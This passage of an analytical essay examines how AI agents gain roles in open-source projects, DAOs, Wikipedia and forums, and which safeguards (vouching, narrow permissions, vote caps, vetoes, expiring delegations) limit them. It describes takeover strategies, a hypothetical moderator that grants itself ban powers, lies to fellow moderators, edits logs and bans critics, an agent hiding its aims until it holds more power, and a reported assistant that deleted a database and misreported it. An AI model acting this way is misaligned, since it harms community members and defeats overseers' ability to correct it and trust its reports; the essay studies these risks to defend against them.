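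An agent can't gain access just by submitting many patches, because no number of them triggers a vouch. But whoever vouches has to rely on some evidence, and an agent can write a sensible introduction. A vouch is also weak protection against a patient impostor such as Jia Tan, for whom Lasse Collin would surely have vouched.

Hashimoto calls the system experimental, and no one has published a measurement of its effect. The check has a gap, because it automatically lets registered bots through, according to his documentation (mitchellh, *Vouch*). Projects can import each other's lists, which saves newcomers from starting again at each project but also spreads mistakes. If a project trusts 20 lists and each has a 1% chance of including a particular bad account, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming the lists make mistakes independently.

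rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, went further and combined the lists from across GitHub into one score per account, with more weight for lists from projects with many stars. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically from this data. That would bring back the kind of score that operators can farm. Anyone with enough GitHub accounts can star their own projects and then vouch for their own agents.

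### Limiting what a role can do

A role is less dangerous if it carries only the powers its task requires. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes such limits for work that people and agents hand to agents. For sensitive tasks, an agent would have access only to particular operations and only while the task lasts. If it passed part of the work to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. A sudden fall in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions.

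A forum could give an agent narrow permissions, letting it hide suspected spam for 24 hours but not delete posts or ban members. Narrow permissions don't prevent people from tricking the agent, as researchers did in *Agents of Chaos*, but they limit what it can be tricked into doing. The agent must also be unable to edit the file that sets its limits, which was uncertain in Bob's arrangement.

In an untested proposal, Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent submits 190 typo fixes, all good, and 10 changes to login code, of which six are good. Its overall success rate is 196 out of 200, or 98%, but its rate on login code is 60%. A project choosing someone to look after the login code should use the 60% figure. Chishti and colleagues likewise propose keeping a separate record for each type of work.

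Separate records are smaller, so they give less certain estimates. If an agent's true failure rate is q, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record.

| Tasks completed without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

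An agent can complete 300 small tasks far sooner than a volunteer can, so a rule based on these figures would again favour agents. Such a rule also works only if the next task goes like the previous ones. An operator who plans to misuse a role once can let the agent behave perfectly until then.

Chishti and colleagues suggest that new agents could deposit money and lose it if their work proves bad. A deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than the possible gain, so a $500 deposit would not protect a fund of $10,000. Requiring a deposit would also exclude newcomers who can't afford it.

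#### Limits on pace and spending

In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an account without write access can have open at once. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux computers, allows each contributor one open AI-assisted pull request at a time. In the earlier model, an agent that submitted two pull requests a day and had 40% accepted reached 20 acceptances in 25 days. With only one open at a time and three days for each review, the same agent would need 20/(⅓ × 0.4) = 150 days. A volunteer who submits one every ten days would be unaffected. An operator can get around the limit by opening more accounts, but this doesn't help any single account build a record faster.

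A limit on each payment is too weak by itself. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment could make 50 payments in a day and spend $50,000. Adding a weekly limit of $2,000 caps the loss at $2,000 for each week that nobody notices the problem. Blockchain accounts can enforce such limits, but none of the six Ethereum standards for delegation and permissions that Xia and colleagues reviewed had reached final status.

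#### Review by a second person

Many projects require one person to propose a change and another to approve it. If each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers will both miss 4% of those faults, and three will all miss 0.8%.

But reviewers often make the same mistake. In February 2026 Moonwell, a lending service on a blockchain, lost $1.78 million after a configuration error priced a token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. A related pull request carried a note that Claude had helped write it, although Moonwell blamed the configuration, not AI-written code. Xia and colleagues write that GitHub's Copilot, a human reviewer and, reportedly, an outside auditor all checked the pull request and missed the fault.

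Review is weaker if one operator controls both the proposing and approving accounts. Fedora lets reviewers use AI for help, but not to decide whether to accept or reject a contribution. Projects also have to review their release packages as well as their published code, because Jia Tan put the script that activated the backdoor only in the release package.

### Why a cap on votes needs identity checks

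A DAO could cap the share of votes an agent can cast. For example, if the rules counted at most 5% of the DAO's tokens from any account, an operator holding 20% in one account would have only a quarter of them counted. Xia and colleagues list this kind of cap among the properties a safe system should have, but found that no current DAO enforces one.

| How the operator holds the tokens | Share that counts |
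|---|---|
| One account with 20% | 5% |
| Two accounts with 10% each | 10% |
| Four accounts with 5% each | 20% |

An operator can open three more accounts for almost nothing, so the cap has no effect until the DAO can tell that one party controls all four. Xia and colleagues found no standard that reliably prevents one party from using several identities. If the DAO required personhood credentials, the operator would have to find three other people willing to lend theirs. A cap that applies only to AI also requires a way to tell agents from people. A cap that applies to everyone avoids that requirement, but the DAO's largest holders would have to vote to reduce their own power.

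A DAO can limit the votes it lends out without checking identities. Arbitrum, for example, reduced Event Horizon's pool by taking tokens back. Capping individual operators would not have fixed the pool's other weakness, which was that agents from many operators can run on one model and make the same mistake.

### Delays, vetoes and delegations that expire

A time lock delays an approved decision, for two days in Compound's case, so that members have time to reread the proposal, withdraw their money or negotiate. Humpy won the vote for the $24 million payment but gave it up before Compound had paid, and the delay probably helped opponents reach that settlement.

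A delay achieves little if nobody can cancel the decision. Beanstalk's attacker used an emergency rule that allowed immediate execution. With a two-day delay but no veto, members would have seen the theft coming, but the program would still have carried it out on the third day. Long delays also hold up urgent repairs.

A veto lets particular people stop a decision that has passed. It doesn't let them spend money, so an agent that captured the veto could block a DAO's decisions but not take its funds. A veto also works only if enough of its holders notice the proposal in time. Suppose a veto needs three of five holders to act within a day, and all five would want to stop the proposal. If each independently has an 80% chance of seeing it in time, at least three will do so in 94% of cases. If each holder's chance falls to 50% over a holiday weekend, the chance of a veto also falls to 50%.

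An expiry date ends a delegation unless someone proposes to renew it, so nobody has to propose a recall. Shreves considers Event Horizon's one-year limit a success because it forced the DAO to make a conscious choice. The case is weak support for this, because almost all the tokens had already been returned by the time the year ended. If L2BEAT had not objected, the limit would have mattered much more.

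Shorter terms limit how long an agent can misuse a role but require more renewal votes. If an agent starts to misuse its role at a random moment and nobody intervenes before the term ends, it keeps the role for another six months on average under a one-year term and six weeks under a three-month term. With three-month terms, 20 agents need 80 renewal votes a year, and members who face that many may approve renewals without reviewing them.

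Under Wikipedia's expiry rule, a bot loses its approval when both it and its operator have been inactive for two years. This clears out abandoned accounts but places no time limit on an active bot.

### Taking a role back

An agent should not vote on its own removal. Suppose it casts 10% of all votes, all against removal, and the other members favour removal by 55% to 45%. Removal then gets 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% of the vote and fails, although most of the other members want it. If the agent's operator has other accounts, those should be excluded too.

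Wikipedia separates stopping a bot from reviewing its approval. Many bots have a stop button, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions or lacks approval. Editors can later reexamine the approval on a public noticeboard and withdraw it, restore it or add conditions. Operators can appeal there too. A quick stop with a slower appeal suits agents well, because a pause of a few days does an agent little harm, while an agent that keeps running can do a lot of damage in an hour.

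People need the right to appeal more than agents do, because moderators will sometimes mistake a person for an agent. The German Wikipedia's rules on AI-generated content allow blocks only when the evidence is very clear, according to The Decoder. Critics of the policy expect endless disputes over suspected violations.

Removing an agent doesn't undo what it did. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the strictest controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. A forum can hide a post before deleting it and suspend a member before banning them. A software project can hold merged code for a week before releasing it. These measures help only if somebody checks the agent's work before the action becomes permanent.

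An agent is hardest to remove when the group can't do without it. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 reports a day, and an agent handles 900 while five volunteers handle 20 each. If the forum removes the agent, it will have 900 unanswered reports by the next evening, so its members may keep an agent they no longer trust. Arbitrum's delegates faced a milder version of this problem when they worried about losing the pool's votes, which counted toward quorum. A forum can test its dependence by switching the agent off for a day while everyone is still happy with it.

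Jia Tan gained control of xz-utils partly by doing work the project depended on. Geomys, a firm of professional open-source maintainers, has a policy that would have prevented that handover. The firm avoids giving outsiders the right to change or release code in projects that it alone maintains, and it prefers to archive projects it abandons. Anyone can then start a new version under their own control, and users can decide whether to trust the new maintainers. But users get no updates until they choose a successor.

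### What the safeguards cost people

Rules that keep agents out often keep newcomers out too. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes projects whose maintainers use agents heavily but now accept outside code by invitation only, or not at all. OpenAI's Codex accepts only invited contributions, and the web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests. Outsiders can still report bugs and request features, but they can't improve a request's chances by writing the code.

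The paper predicts that members will vouch mainly for people like themselves, which would narrow the pool of future maintainers. A project might also look healthy because agents produce plenty of code, while only one person understands it. If that person leaves, nobody is ready to take over. The Zig programming language project, which bans AI contributions, treats reviewing a newcomer's first pull request as an investment in a possible future contributor, and that investment is lost if the newcomer is never admitted.

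*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests judging newcomers by how well they explain their changes and respond to review. This is fairer than rejecting everyone without a sponsor. But the paper acknowledges that if projects use AI to assess these signals, contributors can use AI to fake them just as easily.

Safeguards also take up volunteers' time, which they are supposed to save. If 100 operators each applied for five tasks and every application took volunteers two hours, the group would spend 1,000 hours on approvals. Baltes et al. want organisations that depend on open-source projects to let employees review those projects' code during working hours, which would take some of this burden off volunteers.

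Some identification rules reduce privacy much more than others. Wikipedia requires a bot's page to identify the operator's account so that editors have someone to contact, but the account doesn't need to carry a legal name, so the operator can stay pseudonymous. Checking every voter's identity reduces privacy much more. Someone who votes against a powerful employer's proposal in a DAO may have good reason to avoid any record that links the account to them, even one that an issuer promises to keep secret.

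### Should a community admit disclosed agents?

The main argument for admitting AI agents is that a ban mostly affects honest operators. TomWikiAssist lost its account after disclosing that it was an AI agent, while an undisclosed agent may keep editing. Suppose a community admits a share *a* of disclosed agents and catches a share *d* of hidden ones. If being caught carries no further penalty, an operator has a better chance of keeping an agent active by hiding it whenever 1 − *d* is greater than *a*. Under a total ban, *a* is zero, so hiding is the better option unless the community catches every hidden agent. If the community admits 60% of disclosed agents, hiding is better only when it catches fewer than 40% of hidden ones.

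Disclosure also makes other safeguards possible, such as limits on how fast agents work and separate records of what they do. Libera.Chat's etiquette allows language models in its channels if people learn of them as soon as possible and the people who run the channel agree. A ban would also prevent some useful work. The Scientific Python guide points out that contributors may use AI because of a disability or a language barrier. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, would not let AI edit articles directly but thinks agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*.

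Even a disclosed agent takes up reviewers' time, whereas a ban lets a maintainer close its pull request in seconds without judging the code. Approving an agent is also less informative than approving a person, because the operator can change the model or its instructions the next day while the account keeps its name and record. An agent with permission to act can also follow instructions from the wrong people.

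These objections are much stronger against giving agents an office than against accepting their work. If a disclosed agent submits a bad patch, a reviewer can reject it and the project loses a few minutes. If an agent can ban members or release code, others may discover a mistake only after it has done harm. A project also gives up relatively little by keeping such decisions with people, since an agent can still prepare them. Discourse already makes a similar distinction on its own forum.

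## What small cases can show about larger ones

A forum that appoints a bad AI moderator may lose some posts and a few members. Such cases matter beyond the forum partly because they could be early signs of AI systems gaining power over companies, economies or governments. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for this to happen, AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and work somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Small institutions provide evidence mainly about opportunity, because they show how readily people hand decisions to an agent and how easily they take those decisions back.

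### The argument for early evidence

An agent needs much less skill to run a forum than to run a ministry, and weaker agents are built before stronger ones. If agents tend to accumulate power, they will probably do it first in places where little skill is enough, and their first attempts will often be clumsy.

Grace (2024) argued in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI with unusual values might do better by spreading them openly than by hiding them until it can seize everything, the strategy described in many accounts of AI takeover. An AI that wanted more red vertical stripes near the letter X, for example, could design a flag, promote an emoji or write blog posts. Grace suggested that taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, so there is no bonus for taking all of it.

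Suppose an open campaign has a 50% chance of gaining 1% of all influence, and hiding has a 0.1% chance of gaining all of it. On average, the campaign gains 0.5% of all influence and hiding gains 0.1%. In general, an open campaign with a chance p of gaining a share s does better on average if ps is greater than the chance of gaining everything by hiding.

Readers of the post replied that developers would retrain an AI that openly promoted strange values. If retraining cut the campaign's chance of success from 50% to 5%, the campaign would be worth only 0.05%, and hiding would be the better choice. Good oversight could therefore reduce the number of visible attempts more than the number of agents with such aims. Another reader pointed out that an AI could do both, building an audience now and using it later. A third noted that people often gain small shares of the world by earning money and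 buying property, so partial influence isn't always harmful.

Grace presented *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a short post about values, as a thought rather than a finished theory, but its argument also applies fairly well to positions of authority. An agent that wanted to change what a community discusses would find a moderator's role useful, and far easier to get than control of a government.

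Small institutions also let researchers calculate rates. The monitoring study of posts on X counted incidents but had no figure for how many agents were in use, whereas Wikipedia records how many people stood for administrator and how many won. If a few communities recorded how many of their new office-holders were agents, they could see whether the share was rising.

Several AI models got into outside systems while being tested in 2026. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites two such cases as loss-of-control incidents, but the models had intruded on those systems rather than being given a position by a group.

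### Losing influence through many small handovers

Humans could also lose influence without any agent seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each decision to hand this work to AI can be voluntary and sensible for whoever makes it. But as AI takes over the work, people lose bargaining power, and voting and consumer choice may no longer be enough to protect their interests.

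*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams already exist in software projects. For example, dparkmit contributed to Dify with the help of agents. Contributors who work without agents may be the first to lose influence in these projects.

Delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic way of restoring it. The table applies this test to cases that resemble gradual disempowerment.

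| Case | How decisions passed to AI | How people can take them back |
|---|---|---|
| Event Horizon's pool | A DAO lent it tokens for human voters, and the company replaced the voters with agents | One vote was enough to recall nearly all the tokens |
| Unreviewed pull requests | Developers merge agents' code with no recorded human review | They can start reviewing, but earlier code stays in place |
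| Reddit's Rules Hub | Moderators switch it on to save work | They can switch it off, but may have no replacement if Reddit withdraws Automod |
| AI advice to boards | Directors get used to following it | They can reject it if they still form their own opinions |

None of these handovers is permanent. Convex, which involves no AI, comes closer to being permanent, because people who gave it their Curve tokens cannot simply take the votes back. The Discord server for gay gamers is a poor example of a handover, since a moderator overrode the members' vote to restrict the chatbot. The attack on Matplotlib's maintainer was not a handover, because nobody gave the agent anything.

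Advice is the hardest of these handovers to notice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so a safety check at launch measures a level of influence that later changes. Suppose an AI gives a board 100 recommendations a month, five of them wrong, and the directors catch every error in the recommendations they check. In the first month they check 90% and miss an average of 0.5 errors. If they check a tenth less each month than the month before, then a year later they check about 25% and miss an average of 3.7, even though the AI's error rate and formal powers haven't changed.

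*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption, and describes a scenario in which people never challenge the systems that make their decisions. In the small cases, people did object, as L2BEAT did to the voting pool and Wikipedia's editors did to TomWikiAssist. People might not have objected to a less noticeable handover.

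### Warning levels, applied to a forum moderator

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed a scale for tracking loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate attacks. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal trouble, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. They list seven indicators:

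- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuing a wrong goal picked up in training
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

A hypothetical astronomy forum makes an openly labelled agent a moderator and lets it hide suspected spam. Nobody tells the agent to seek further powers. The table shows how this case could move up the scale.

| Level | Main criteria | What the moderator does |
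|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use | Hides spam as instructed |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or tests | Gives itself the power to ban members on a test copy of the forum |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | Does the same once on the live forum |
| 3, high | Two or more indicators in one system, or a consistent pattern across deployments | Also tells the other moderators that the owner approved the change |
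| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Also edits the log and bans members who want to remove it |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large-scale | Does not reach this level while the owner can shut it down |

When the agent takes the power to ban, it acquires resources without authorisation, a category that includes raising its own permissions. The false statement is also deception, and banning critics is self-preservation.

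Level 4 is hard to apply to a single case because the scale is meant for the overall state of AI. The moderator meets three of the criteria in the table, but one forum is not a widespread problem, and it is unclear whether a case must meet them all. The same difficulty arises with a real case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. The researchers link this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Together with concealment and harm, that makes three indicators, yet few people would call the incident one step short of an emergency. The scale's designers take no position on the current level.

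The case was also at level 0 when the agent became a moderator, because gaining a position is not an indicator. It would stay at level 0 even if members were pleased with the agent's work, made it an administrator, and then gave it control of the forum's money. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually as models accumulate influence, but their indicators mostly detect broken rules and would miss power that people grant willingly.

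The classification would change again if the operator had secretly ordered the agent to take the power to ban. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing misuse by people separately from risks that arise within AI systems. Anyone classifying the forum case would therefore need the agent's instructions and logs to choose among the four explanations for its behaviour.

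### Objections and replies

#### Reported cases are the visible ones

TomWikiAssist admitted that it was an AI agent, and MJ Rathbun published its attack on a blog. A discreet agent would leave no such public evidence, so the known cases may involve the least competent agents.

A community can get a partial estimate of how many office-holders are hidden AI agents by checking every new one instead of waiting for scandals. If it checks 300 promotions with a method that catches every agent and finds none, a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible. If the method catches only 30% of agents, the plausible rate rises to 3.3%, and if it catches almost none, a clean result is almost no evidence that agents are rare. A low count is therefore a starting point for monitoring. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* stresses the same point about its own finding that loss of control is only weakly plausible.

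#### Operators stand behind many of the cases

Erik gave Bob its merge rights, and Event Horizon gave its agents their votes, so these cases are poor evidence that agents seek power. They are better evidence that agents have opportunities to gain it, because a group that gives an operator's agent a role for good work would probably give the same role to an agent that wanted it for its own reasons. A tally of cases should separate roles sought by operators from roles sought by agents, so that growing ambition among operators isn't mistaken for ambition in the agents themselves.

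#### A capable agent might behave well while the stakes are low

An agent that planned to misuse a large role would have good reason to behave perfectly in a small one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has such a plan, and that a trustworthy agent never misbehaves. The table shows how much two years of good behaviour should change the 10% estimate, depending on how often an untrustworthy agent slips up.

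| Chance of a visible slip each month | Chance the agent is untrustworthy after 24 clean months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

The most serious objection is that an agent could behave well in a small role while planning to misbehave in a larger one. If it never reveals the plan, its good record is no evidence of what it would do with more power. Borah's experiment supports this objection, since models that shared fairly among equals often took nearly everything as king. The reply is that weaker agents come first and are more likely to give themselves away. Observing them can show whether this kind of planning occurs at all, but only if people do so before agents become good at hiding it. Bad behaviour in a small role is therefore much more informative than good behaviour.

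#### States have defences that forums lack

An attacker used a flash loan to take over Beanstalk, but nobody can take over a parliament that way. States have courts, police, identity checks and officials who know each other, so the rate at which agents gain power in forums doesn't predict the rate in governments.

Some of these defences, however, depend on people doing the work. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state loses this check as AI replaces its human staff. Formal rules can also fail, as when Kazakhstan's requirement that directors be natural persons did not keep SKAI off a board. Small cases can show which defences fail first. A reviewer may stop reading, for example, or nobody may use a veto in time.

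### When an incident counts as a warning

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", a minor disaster that persuades everyone to act before a major one. Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster warns only people who already understand what it means. In its example, an AI controlling intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. In a comment quoted under the post, the writer Gwern says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Early attempts will also look amateurish, which makes them easy to dismiss.

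People still disagree about whether the agent or its operator was responsible for the attack on Matplotlib's maintainer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that without a shared definition of loss of control, early warning shots could be difficult to identify.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the features an event needs to prompt action against the danger of superintelligence. Among other things, it should be early enough, sudden, shocking and unexpected, and people should blame AI for it. A voluntary handover lacks most of these features. If a forum's moderators accept a little more automatic enforcement every month, no single change is shocking, so gradual disempowerment may be the kind of loss least likely to produce a warning.

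Members of a community who disagree about AI in general can more easily agree on whether an agent has sought power without being told to if they decide in advance what would count. They might require, for instance, that the agent has gained a power over other members, that its logs contain no instruction to seek that power, and that it does the same when somebody reruns it.

One reply to Elmore's post argues that accidents, whether or not they alarm the public, are useful mainly as cases for engineers to study, the way investigators study plane crashes. But crash investigators have flight recorders, and outsiders have no equivalent records of the Matplotlib attack.
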